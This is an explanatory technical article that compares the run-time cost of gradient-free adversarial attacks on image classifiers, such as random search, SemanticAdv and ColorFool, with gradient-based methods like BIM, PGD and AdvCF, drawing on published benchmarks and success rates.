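# Gradient-free adversarial attacks and their run-time cost compared with gradient-based methods

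## How the two kinds of attack work and what makes them slow or fast

An adversarial attack alters an input so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list, and they call the altered image an adversarial example. They use attacks to measure how reliable a model is in the worst case and to learn what a hostile person could do to it. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internals to calculate which change to make, while a gradient-free attack tries changes, looks at the model's output and keeps the changes that work. Gradient-free attacks are often slower, but whether they are, and by how much, depends on a few quantities that one can estimate before running anything.

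A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for an image x of class y as a valid image whose top-scoring class is not y and whose distance from x is at most ε (epsilon). Distance is usually the largest change to any single number, so ε = 8/255 allows each colour value to move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Attacks under such a limit are called norm-bounded. Unrestricted attacks only require the image to still look natural, so they can make large changes of colour, for example. Most attacks also need a loss, a number that rises as the model becomes less sure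 of the right class, because the label alone doesn't show progress until it changes.

### Following the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of d numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each channel. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that brightness increases. The simplest gradient-based attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes this list once and changes every brightness value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Even at the smallest ε tested, 2 steps out of 255, the attack halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier.

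They then turned the single move into a loop, the basic iterative method (BIM), which other authors call I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

At each step the attack computes the gradient at the current image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel value by a small amount α in that direction. The Clip operation then brings back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0–255 scale and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose that number by rule of thumb, as enough to reach the edge of the allowed region while keeping the computation manageable.

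Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop from a random starting point inside the allowed region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this form standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regard the two methods as nearly identical apart from the starting point. Mądry and colleagues also looked at why so few steps are enough. On small images of digits and objects, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several examples. The loss rose quickly and levelled off, and the final values were close together with no outliers, so extra restarts gained little. Larger problems can take longer. Carlini and colleagues put the usual figure at under 100 or under 1,000 iterations for ε = 8/255, and cite one case that needed a million.

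All of this assumes that the gradient helps find adversarial examples. In some models, the gradient vanishes or points in the wrong direction even though adversarial examples lie close to the input. Researchers call this gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise running a gradient-free attack as a check. If it succeeds where a gradient-based attack with full access to the model fails, masking is the likely reason.

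### Random search

Random search, which Andriushchenko and colleagues trace to Rastrigin in 1963, needs no derivative at all:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the loss.
2. Draw a random change and add it to the current image.
3. Correct the result so that it stays within the allowed limits.
4. Run the model on this candidate.
5. If the label has changed, stop. If the loss has risen, keep the candidate as the new current image; otherwise discard it.
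6. Go back to step 2 until the budget, the largest permitted number of trials, runs out.

A cruder version starts every trial from the original image, keeping no partial gains, and stops at the first one that flips the label. Andriushchenko and colleagues reserve the name for the iterative procedure, but both versions draw candidates at random and appear in practice. Trials in the cruder version do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can test dozens in one batch. In the iterative version, each trial has to wait for the result of the last, just as each step of BIM does.

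### Gradient-free, black-box and gradient-estimating

"Gradient-free" describes how an attack picks its changes and "black-box" describes what the attacker has access to, though writers often use the terms as if they meant the same thing. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs, called queries, and read the outputs. In the score-based black-box setting, the model returns its scores or probabilities, and in the decision-based or "hard-label" setting, it returns only the winning class. *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), adds a middle setting in which the model returns scores for only the top few classes. Attackers generally need more queries when they get less information, and Carlini and colleagues describe hard-label attacks as much slower for that reason.

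Whether an attack uses gradients is separate from whether the attacker can see the model's weights. Someone who owns a model can still attack it with random search, which needs no gradients. A black-box attack can use gradients through transfer, because an adversarial example made against one model often fools another. The attacker builds the example with BIM or PGD on an accessible model, called the surrogate, and sends only the finished image to the target.

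Gradient-estimating attacks are hard to classify. They send slightly shifted copies of the image to the model, compare the scores and work out an approximate gradient, which they then follow as PGD would. Carlini and colleagues list three such methods as gradient-free attacks, and Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) in effect classify them the same way in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. Suya and colleagues keep estimators separate from gradient-free attacks. An estimator is gradient-free in the sense that it never calculates the derivative, but it deserves its own name because its run time follows a different pattern. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe the widely used estimator, which needs m + 1 evaluations of the model to make a single estimate from m random directions.

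### The price of a step and the price of a trial

For any of these attacks, the time spent on one input is roughly

T = S + n · c

where S is the one-off set-up, n the number of steps or trials, and c the cost of each. Set-up covers whatever happens once, such as dividing an image into regions or training a surrogate. If one piece of set-up serves many images, each image bears only its share. It is easy to leave out. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that attacks which save queries by means of surrogates do not count the computation that went into training those surrogates, which on ImageNet is considerable.

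Each random trial requires one forward pass, which computes the model's output from its input, plus the work of preparing the candidate. In Square Attack, a random search over square patches of pixels, the forward pass takes most of the time, but this may not be true of an attack that does elaborate image processing before each query.

A gradient step needs a forward pass and then a backward pass, which carries derivatives from the loss back through the layers. Together they are usually estimated to take as much computation as three forward passes. That estimate comes from training, where the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the data. According to *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016), each set of gradients takes as much arithmetic as the whole forward pass. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients. *LoRA Without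 Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post on more efficient ways to fine-tune models, breaks down the arithmetic for a layer with an N × N matrix of weights. The forward pass takes N² multiply-and-add operations, passing the gradient back to the layer's input takes another N², and computing the weight gradient takes a third N². A gradient step therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes if the attack code skips the weight gradients, and three if it computes them.

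The research institute Epoch AI found that the ratio of backward to forward operations in training can range from 1:1 to 3:1, though it is usually near 2:1 for deep networks. The extremes matter little for attacks. The 1:1 ratio arises in the first layer, where training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the image, but an attack does. The 3:1 ratio includes updating the weights, which an attack doesn't do. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a gradient step takes as many operations as two to three forward passes, though the time it takes may not always match.

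Iteration counts can hide these differences. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, instead counts every forward and backward pass, because some attacks make one of each per iteration while others add restarts or tune their own settings inside the loop.

If each gradient step takes as long as three forward passes and each random trial takes as long as one, ten steps of BIM take as long as 30 random trials. With equal set-up time, fresh random trials are therefore faster on average when more than one in 30 succeeds. Against PGD with 100 steps, the threshold is one in 300. This comparison assumes that the gradient-based attack runs all its steps. If it stops as soon as the label changes, random trials need a higher success rate to be faster.

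### How many trials it takes

Suppose each fresh trial on a given image succeeds independently with probability p. The expected number of trials until the first success is 1/p. All N trials in the budget fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The values for a budget of 500 trials are as follows.

| Success chance per trial, p | Expected trials with no limit | Success within 500 trials | Average trials spent under the limit |
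|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99.3% | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 39.4% | 394 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 4.9% | 488 |

When p drops tenfold between the second row and the third, the attack goes from almost always succeeding to failing on most attempts, and it takes four times as long. The attacker would need about 4,600 trials to get back to a 99% chance of success at p = 0.001. Carlini and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a system fails once in a billion random inputs and a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

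In a real set of images p varies, and its average is a poor guide. If half the images have p = 0.02 and the other half cannot be fooled, the average is 0.01. The table gives a 99% success rate for that value, but the attack succeeds on only 50% of the images. It also spends about 275 trials per image instead of 99, because it uses the full budget on every image it cannot fool. Variation in p always lowers the success rate below what the average suggests, and a few images that are hard to fool can account for most of the run time. The formula also does not cover the iterative version of random search, because the chance of success changes as the loss rises.

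### Why dimensions matter

At least for small changes, p depends mostly on the number of dimensions. Over a short distance the loss is almost linear, so a step changes it by about the product of the step's length, the gradient's length and the cosine of the angle between them. A step along the gradient has a cosine of 1. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions as about 1/√n. For n = 150,528 that is 0.0026, and the average absolute value is slightly lower, √(2/(πn)) or about 0.002. A random step is therefore almost at right angles to the gradient and changes the loss by about one five-hundredth as much as a gradient step of the same length, in the wrong direction half the time.

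The same geometry determines how far an input must move to cross the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance R, the distance to it along a direction whose angle to the shortest path has cosine c is R/c. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) derives this relation for a linear model. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for inputs with d dimensions, random noise has to be about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial change to alter the model's answer, provided the boundary does not curve too much. For ImageNet classifiers the factor is about 400. This is why a classifier can still label a photograph correctly under heavy random noise but mislabel it after an adversarial change too small to see.

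Keeping partial gains helps, but progress is slow. If the loss were exactly linear, random search with steps of equal length in uniformly random directions would need roughly 79,000 accepted changes before their sum had a cosine of even 0.5 with the gradient. Half of all draws would be rejected, so this would take about 158,000 trials. The estimate is crude, but it is consistent with the remark by Carlini and colleagues that black-box attacks with more than 100,000 queries are not unusual. A backward pass computes all 150,528 entries of the gradient at once and takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes. Measuring the entries one at a time, by slightly changing each input number, would take 150,529 queries. Practical random searches do better than the estimate because they do not draw uniformly from all directions. Suya and colleagues consider finding a good low-dimensional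 search space the key to score-based gradient-free attacks.

Recolouring is such a space. ColorFool, which gives regions of an image new random colours until the label changes, searches over a handful of colour values rather than pixels. An imaginary attack that shifts two colour values in each of four regions would search over eight numbers. In eight dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of 0.29 with the gradient. Under the linear approximation, and counting the draws that go the wrong way, the gradient's advantage per forward pass falls from more than three hundredfold in pixel space to between twofold and fourfold. A trial can also jump anywhere in the permitted range of colours instead of taking a short step, and if adversarial colourings fill even 1% of that range, 500 trials will almost certainly hit one.

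Searching fewer dimensions requires a larger change to the image. Fawzi and colleagues found that the smallest change that flips the label within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space is about √(d/m) times the smallest change overall. On four networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, their measurements were on average within 10% of that prediction. At m = 8 and d = 150,528, the factor is about 137. A space of recolourings is not a random subspace, so the exact factor does not apply, but a smaller space should still require a larger change. A norm-bounded attack can rarely make changes that large, but an unrestricted attack can, as long as the picture still looks natural. Random trials therefore have a realistic chance of matching the speed of gradient-based methods in unrestricted attacks.

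## ColorFool: random recolouring until the label changes

Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) designed *ColorFool*, a recolouring attack, for someone who sees only the class the model predicts. It builds on an even simpler attack.

### SemanticAdv, the forerunner

People recognise objects mainly by their shape, so they can still recognise a car after its colour changes. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) bases an attack on this, which later papers call SemanticAdv or SAE. The attack works in the HSV colour space, which describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (how bright it is). Each trial draws two random numbers, adds one to the hue of every pixel and the other to the saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. The attack stops when the classifier's label changes, or after 1,000 trials.

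The hue shift can take any value from the first trial. The saturation shift starts at zero and its range widens evenly with each trial, because Hosseini and Poovendran wanted to change saturation as little as possible. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, yet it fooled a VGG16 network on more than 14% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. With the full 1,000 trials, the network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, so the attack succeeded on about 94% of the images the network had classified correctly. The attack searches over only two numbers, whereas a pixel attack on the same images would search over 3,072.

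### The algorithm

Shifting every colour by the same amount can turn faces green and grass purple. ColorFool holds back where people would notice an odd colour and changes the rest of the image freely:

1. A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 150 kinds of object or surface, divides the image into regions. ColorFool treats people, vegetation, water and sky as sensitive. Everything else, such as walls and curtains, is non-sensitive.
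2. The attack converts the image to the Lab colour space, where L is lightness, a runs from green (−128) to red (+127), and b runs from blue (−128) to yellow (+127).
3. It draws a random shift of a and a random shift of b from the range permitted for each kind of region.
4. It multiplies the shifts by n/N, where n is the number of the current trial and N is the largest number allowed.
5. It adds the scaled shifts to the pixels, leaves L unchanged, puts the regions back together, and converts the result to ordinary RGB values.
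6. It runs the classifier. If the answer differs from the one for the original image, the attack stops. Otherwise it discards the candidate and goes back to step 3, until it has made N trials.

The permitted ranges depend on the lowest and highest values of a and b already in the region, written here as min and max.

| Region | Permitted shift of a | Permitted shift of b | Colours after a full-strength shift |
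|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Vegetation | −128 − min a to −max a | −min b to 127 − max b | Between green and yellow |
| Water | −128 − min a to −max a | −128 − min b to −max b | Between green and blue |
| Sky | −128 − min a to −max a | −128 − min b to −max b | Between green and blue |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | Anywhere |

The formulas keep each sensitive region inside one quarter of the colour plane. If a sky has a values between −10 and −2 and b values between −40 and −20, the attack may shift a by −118 to +2 and b by −88 to +20, so no pixel ends up on the red or yellow side. A scaled-down shift moves the colours only part of the way, so an orange sunset may end up between its original colour and that quarter, while a blue sky stays inside it.

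The original formulas use one pair of colour shifts for all non-sensitive regions and one pair each for vegetation, water and sky, so there are at most eight numbers to search. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) describes the attack with a separate pair for each non-sensitive region, which would make the search larger in a cluttered scene. If a person (a sensitive region) fills the frame, ColorFool can change almost nothing, so extra trials won't help much.

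ColorFool is a cruder kind of random search that doesn't build on partial progress from earlier trials. The trials differ only in their random draws and in the factor n/N, which has a large effect on run time.

### Why a larger budget slows down easy images

At the start, n/N is close to zero. With N = 1,000, the first candidate shifts a and b by at most 0.128 on a scale of 255 units, so after rounding it may be almost identical to the original. The tenth shifts them by at most 1.28. Shamsabadi and colleagues chose this schedule to avoid large colour changes in the first trials. SemanticAdv allows any hue from the first trial, so it can fool a classifier on that trial far more often.

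Suppose that an image's label changes as soon as the factor reaches 0.1. That happens at trial 50 if N = 500, at trial 100 if N = 1,000 and at trial 150 if N = 1,500, so the attack takes three times as long with the largest budget as with the smallest on the same image and classifier. In random search at a fixed strength, raising the budget adds no time on images whose labels change early. In ColorFool, raising N allows more trials on a hard image but also slows the attack on an easy one.

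Real images are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold. If a trial at strength s = n/N succeeds with probability p(s), and p stays small, the chance that the first n trials all fail is roughly

exp( −N · ∫ p(s) ds ), with the integral running from 0 to n/N.

If the success probability p is proportional to the strength s, p = k · s, half of all runs finish within about √(2 · ln 2 · N/k) trials. For an image with a 50% chance at full strength (k = 0.5), this gives 37 trials at N = 500 and 64 at N = 1,500. Tripling the budget therefore multiplies the count by about 1.7 rather than 3, though the factor gets closer to 3 if p rises more steeply. The larger budget also makes the successful image milder, with a typical strength of 0.04 instead of 0.07. An attack that used full strength from the start would need two trials on average for this image, so nearly all of ColorFool's trials would go towards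 keeping the colours natural rather than finding an adversarial example.

Any trial count therefore has to be reported with N, but Shamsabadi and colleagues do not state their N. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, later ran ColorFool with 500 trials. Agarla and Cavallaro (2024), in *GLoFool*, allow 1,500 trials for a successor with a similar schedule.

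### Success on the attacked model and on others

The ImageNet test used 3,000 validation images, three from each of the 1,000 classes. Shamsabadi and colleagues calculated the success rate as the share of all images whose predicted label the attack changed, whether or not the original prediction was correct. ResNet50, the most accurate of their three classifiers, classified only 72.6% of the clean images correctly, so more than a quarter of the attacks on it started from a wrong label. Classifiers are often unsure about such images, so their labels may take fewer trials to change.

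The comparison included three gradient-based attacks: BIM, DeepFool and SparseFool. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest estimated decision boundary, and SparseFool tries to change as few pixels as possible. The table shows the results for images made to fool ResNet50.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success on ResNet50 | Transfer to ResNet18 | Transfer to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Yes | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
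| DeepFool | Yes | 98.3% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| SparseFool | Yes | 98.7% | 16.7% | 17.6% |
| SemanticAdv | No | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool | No | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |

On the attacked model, ColorFool's success rate is about seven percentage points lower than those of DeepFool and SparseFool. Its apparent advantage over BIM depends on the set-up. When Shamsabadi and colleagues ran BIM on the same 3,000 images for their later paper, it succeeded on all of them against ResNet50, while ColorFool stayed at 91.7%.

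ColorFool's main advantage over BIM is that its images transfer better to other classifiers. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that this is because BIM overfits its changes to the parameters of one network, which random recolouring cannot do. The advantage shrinks when the target classifier is stronger than the one the images were made against. ColorFool images made against AlexNet, the weakest of the three classifiers, fooled ResNet50 only 11.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for BIM.

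SemanticAdv transfers best, but it produces unnatural colours across the whole image. Part of the gap may come from the implementation. Shamsabadi and colleagues reimplemented SemanticAdv, and their formula omits the original's slowly widening saturation range. If their code omitted it too, their version made stronger colour changes than Hosseini and Poovendran intended.

ColorFool's natural-colour limits slightly lower its success rate. ColorFool-r, a variant without them, reached 94.8% on ResNet50, compared with 91.7% for ColorFool. Both versions scored 5.24 on an automatic measure of image quality, although Shamsabadi and colleagues describe ColorFool-r's colours as unrealistic. The measure evidently does not detect unrealistic colours.

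Many successes also change the label only to a similar one, since ImageNet has 130 classes for dogs alone and an attack succeeds if it turns one breed into another. In their later paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the classes into 11 broad groups and measured how often the new label fell in a different group. By this measure, ColorFool's success rate on ResNet50 dropped to 40.0%. The gradient-based attacks BIM and DeepFool had the same weakness, dropping to 40.5% and 35.8%.

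Failed attacks also add to the run time, because each one uses all N trials. At a success rate of 91.7% and N = 1,000, they add 83 trials to the average per image. They add many more against stronger classifiers. Agarla and Cavallaro ran ColorFool on 1,000 ImageNet-style images and found a success rate of 93.0% against ResNet-18, but 75.8% against DeiT-B, a vision transformer, and 50.7% against ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network. With N = 1,000, failures against ConvNeXt-L would add about 490 trials to the average per image.

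### Defended classifiers

Defences against adversarial examples mostly target small changes. To test whether they stop recolouring, Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three versions of a ResNet110 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The first was trained normally, and the second with Prototype Conformity Loss, a training objective meant to make the classifier harder to fool. The third combined that loss with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial images, here made with BIM.

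| Training of ResNet110 | BIM | DeepFool | SparseFool | SemanticAdv | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 85.5% | 99.4% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| Prototype Conformity Loss | 56.0% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 100% |
| The same loss with adversarial training | 50.0% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The defences cut BIM's success almost in half but did not reduce ColorFool's. On a set of scene photographs, a detector that compares the classifier's output before and after the image is passed through simple filters caught 95% of BIM's images and 99% of DeepFool's, but only 25% of ColorFool's.

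These results show that the defences were built for another kind of change, not that recolouring is hard to defend against. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 network on randomly recoloured images, and it kept 69.1% accuracy under SemanticAdv, compared with 5.7% without that training. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 × 32 pixels, so a segmentation network trained on full-size scenes may find few regions in them, which would let ColorFool recolour nearly the whole image. Consistent with this, ColorFool and ColorFool-r scored almost the same on that dataset.

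More recently, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) got a different result on larger images. In *SCOOTER*, they ran SemanticAdv against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 2,966 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly, and it fooled the network on only 14.2% of them. The 74 human judges also noticed the changes, rating the adversarial images −1.06 on average and untouched photographs 0.92, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fazlija and colleagues did not test ColorFool, whose colour limits might help with the human judges but would hardly make the network easier to fool. At a success rate of 14.2% and a limit of 1,000 trials, failures alone add more than 850 trials to the average per image.

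### How many trials a run takes

Because ColorFool draws its colours at random, two runs on the same image can take different numbers of trials. Shamsabadi and colleagues measured this by attacking 13 ImageNet images from different classes 500 times each on ResNet50. They recorded the success rate for each image, the number of trials until success and the number of different wrong classes ResNet50 predicted.

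For the images that ColorFool flipped in every run, the median number of trials was low, and the number varied little between runs. Most runs on a given image also ended in the same wrong class. The difficulty of flipping an image for a given classifier therefore seems fairly stable, so adding images to a timing experiment will usually be more informative than adding repeats. However, thirteen images are too few to estimate an average for ImageNet.

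The small variation is probably partly due to the schedule. Random recolouring at a fixed strength would have given trial counts that varied more. When every trial has the same small chance of success, the standard deviation of the trial count is about as large as its average. When the chance rises in proportion to n/N, as in the example above, the standard deviation is only about half the average, and with a sharp threshold it is smaller still.

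### Where the time goes

Shamsabadi and colleagues report trial counts but no times in seconds. The algorithm does show where the time must go. Running the segmentation network and converting the original image to Lab need to happen only once per image. Every trial then has to

- draw up to eight random numbers and scale them,
- add the shifts to the a and b values of the pixels,
- convert the whole image from Lab back to RGB and round it,
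- resize the image if the classifier needs a fixed input size, and
- run one forward pass and compare the answer with the original one.

Drawing the random numbers takes almost no time, but the colour conversion may be slow. ColorFool works at the photograph's own resolution, and a 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 classifier input. If the conversion runs on the main processor and each candidate must then be copied to the graphics card, this step could take longer than the forward pass, and counting queries would understate the time each trial takes.

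Even if the conversion took no time, ColorFool's schedule would make it hard to match BIM's speed. By the 30th trial, when BIM would have finished ten steps, ColorFool with N = 500 has reached a strength of only 0.06, which limits the shift to about 8 units of a or b. It can match BIM only on images whose label changes under a shift that small. With N = 1,500, the limit falls to 2.6 units.

Batching could recover much of that time. An attacker could prepare 50 candidates with the right strengths, classify them together on a graphics card and keep the earliest success. The result would be the same as with the one-at-a-time loop that Shamsabadi and colleagues describe, and at most 49 candidates would be wasted. Batching doesn't reduce the number of queries, so it wouldn't help against a remote service that charges for or limits them. Zhao and colleagues published the first timing, measuring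 40 seconds per image with 500 trials.

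## ColorFool and a gradient-based colour filter timed on one GPU

Zhao and colleagues measured those 40 seconds while comparing ColorFool with their own attack, Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF), which took 12 seconds per image on the same graphics card. ColorFool recolours an image at random until the label changes, while AdvCF uses gradients to choose the colours. Both attacks change colours and leave shapes alone, so they are easier to compare with each other than with an attack on individual pixels. The test still doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because the two attacks recolour images in different ways and had different budgets.

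### A colour curve that gradients can bend

AdvCF imitates the "curves" tool in photo editors such as Photoshop and Lightroom. The tool shows a graph that assigns a new brightness to every old brightness in a colour channel. A straight diagonal line leaves the image as it was, and bending the line makes some tones brighter or darker. AdvCF builds the line from K straight pieces of equal width, and a parameter θₖ controls how steeply piece k rises. A value x between 0 and 1 that falls in piece k becomes

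F(x) = [ θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (K·x − (k − 1)) · θₖ ] / (θ₁ + … + θ_K)

The sum θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ gives the height at which piece k starts. The term K·x − (k − 1) runs from 0 to 1 across the piece, and dividing by the total makes the curve end at 1. With K = 4 and parameters 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the second piece is three times as steep as the others, and the curve maps 0.1 to 0.07, 0.4 to 0.47 and 0.6 to 0.73.

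Red, green and blue each have their own curve, so K = 64 gives 192 numbers to adjust. All pixels with the same red value get the same new red value, wherever they are in the picture. AdvCF therefore needs no segmentation network, but it can't leave a face unchanged while recolouring the wall behind it.

The attack adjusts the curves as follows:

1. Set every θ to 1/K, which leaves the image unchanged.
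2. Run the classifier on the filtered image and compute the loss. Here the loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it drops below zero when the label changes.
3. Run a backward pass to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters.
4. Move the parameters a fixed distance α against the gradient: θ ← θ − α · g/‖g‖.
5. Bring any θ outside the range from 1/K to ε/K back to the nearest limit.
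6. Apply the new curves to the original image and return to step 2, until the attack has made T steps.

AdvCF's backward pass runs through the classifier to the pixels, as in BIM, and then through the curves. For a 299 × 299 image, this extra stage reduces 268,203 pixel derivatives to 192. An AdvCF step should therefore take slightly longer than a BIM step.

In AdvCF, ε limits the shape of the curve, not the change to a pixel. With K = 64 and ε = 16, the settings in the timing test, the slope of a piece can range from 0.06 to 13 times that of the diagonal. The curve always rises, so the order of tones within a channel stays the same even when the colours change a lot.

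*Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) describes an earlier version, ACE, which uses the same curve without the upper limit of ε/K. Instead, ACE adds to the loss a penalty that grows as the parameters move away from 1/K. It uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step, for up to 500 iterations.

### The timing test

Zhao and colleagues ran six attacks against Inception-v3, using 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. All the tests ran on one NVIDIA Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics card released in 2016. The five gradient-based attacks each made 100 iterations per image. They allowed ColorFool 500 trials because it does not use gradients.

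Besides AdvCF, the gradient-based attacks were I-FGSM (another name for BIM), DDN, ReColorAdv and cAdv. DDN changes pixels directly, as I-FGSM does, but limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the largest change to any one value. ReColorAdv optimises a single function that replaces each colour in the image with another, with a penalty that keeps similar colours from moving apart. cAdv converts the photograph to greyscale and recolours it with a pre-trained network, using gradients to adjust the colour hints that guide the network.

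The table shows the time per image and the success rates. The four columns on the right show how often images made against Inception-v3 also fooled other classifiers.

| Attack | Seconds per image | Inception-v3 (attacked) | AlexNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10 | 100.0% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| DDN | 10 | 100.0% | 25.9% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 34.6% |
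| AdvCF | 12 | 88.7% | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% |
| cAdv | 15 | 93.0% | 58.6% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 15 | 90.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| ColorFool | 40 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 29.3% |

Zhao and colleagues deliberately matched the attacks' transfer rates. Any attack succeeds more often if it may change the image more, so a fair test has to hold something constant. They could not hold visible damage constant because the attacks alter images in such different ways. They chose transfer instead, partly because it is more informative about practical attacks. They ran AdvCF first, then loosened the limits of I-FGSM, DDN, ReColorAdv and cAdv until their transfer rates came close to AdvCF's. I-FGSM, for example, ended up with a limit of 16/255. The matching worked on three of the four classifiers, but on AlexNet the two pixel attacks stayed at or below about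 30% while the colour attacks reached 57% to 70%.

Matching the attacks on white-box success would have been unfair to ColorFool, because the other five can use the weights of Inception-v3 and ColorFool uses only its outputs. The white-box column therefore compares attacks with different access to the model. An attacker without the weights can still run ColorFool directly on Inception-v3 and fool it on 60.2% of the images. The same attacker could run AdvCF only on a surrogate, and AdvCF images made against the other four classifiers fooled Inception-v3 at most 17.2% of the time. ColorFool needs up to 500 queries per image to reach its higher rate, while a transferred image needs one.

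ColorFool's success rate is higher on AlexNet (69.6%) than on Inception-v3, the model it attacked (60.2%). The two rates may have different denominators, since in the ACE experiments Zhao and colleagues calculated transfer only on images that both classifiers had given the same label. The transfer figures may also include failed runs, which end with a full-strength recolouring that could well fool AlexNet even though it did not fool Inception-v3.

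### Where the extra 28 seconds come from

ColorFool took 3.3 times as long per image as AdvCF and succeeded less often. Dividing the time per image by the success rate gives the average time per successful attack. Against Inception-v3, this was about 66 seconds for ColorFool (40/0.602) and 13.5 seconds for AdvCF (12/0.887), nearly a fivefold difference. For images that fooled ResNet50 by transfer, the averages were 96 and 34 seconds, nearly a threefold difference.

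Run time divided by the full budget was 0.08 seconds per ColorFool trial and 0.12 seconds per AdvCF step. By this measure a trial takes less time than a gradient step, and ColorFool is slower overall because it can make up to five times as many trials as AdvCF makes steps.

However, 0.08 seconds is a lower bound, because ColorFool stops as soon as the label changes. ColorFool failed on 39.8% of the images and used all 500 trials on each, so the failures alone add 199 trials to the average per image. The average therefore lies between 199 and 500, and a trial took between 0.08 and 0.20 seconds if the set-up time was negligible. If the successful runs needed 100 trials on average, a trial took about 0.15 seconds, a successful run 15 seconds and a failed run 77 seconds. ColorFool would then be almost as fast as AdvCF on the images it can fool, and most of its run time would be on the images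 it cannot.

Even 0.08 seconds is more than a forward pass should need. I-FGSM took 0.10 seconds per gradient step, and a forward pass requires a third to a half of the computation in that step, so it should take 0.03 to 0.05 seconds. The rest of the time in each trial is probably spent converting colours and preparing the candidate image.

More trials would not have helped ColorFool much. On the same images and classifier, Zhao and colleagues measured a success rate of 64.6% with 1,000 trials and 65.4% with 1,500. Tripling the budget from 500 trials thus gains about five percentage points, but it would raise the failed images' contribution to the average number of trials per image from 199 to 519. Nobody has published a test of ColorFool with only 100 trials. It would take at most 20 seconds per image, and the success rate might fall less than the smaller budget suggests, because the colour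 shifts would still reach full strength by the last trial.

Some of the gradient-based attacks were given more iterations than they needed. In the ACE experiments, BIM fooled Inception-v3 on 99.1% of the images with ten steps and a perturbation limit of only 2 out of 255. At 0.10 seconds per step, this takes one second per image, a fortieth of ColorFool's time, but the resulting images rarely fooled other classifiers. AdvCF needs more steps, and in an earlier version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues found that its success rate levels off within 100 iterations. The published AdvCF algorithm always runs every step, so stopping when the label first changes would reduce its average time to below 12 seconds.

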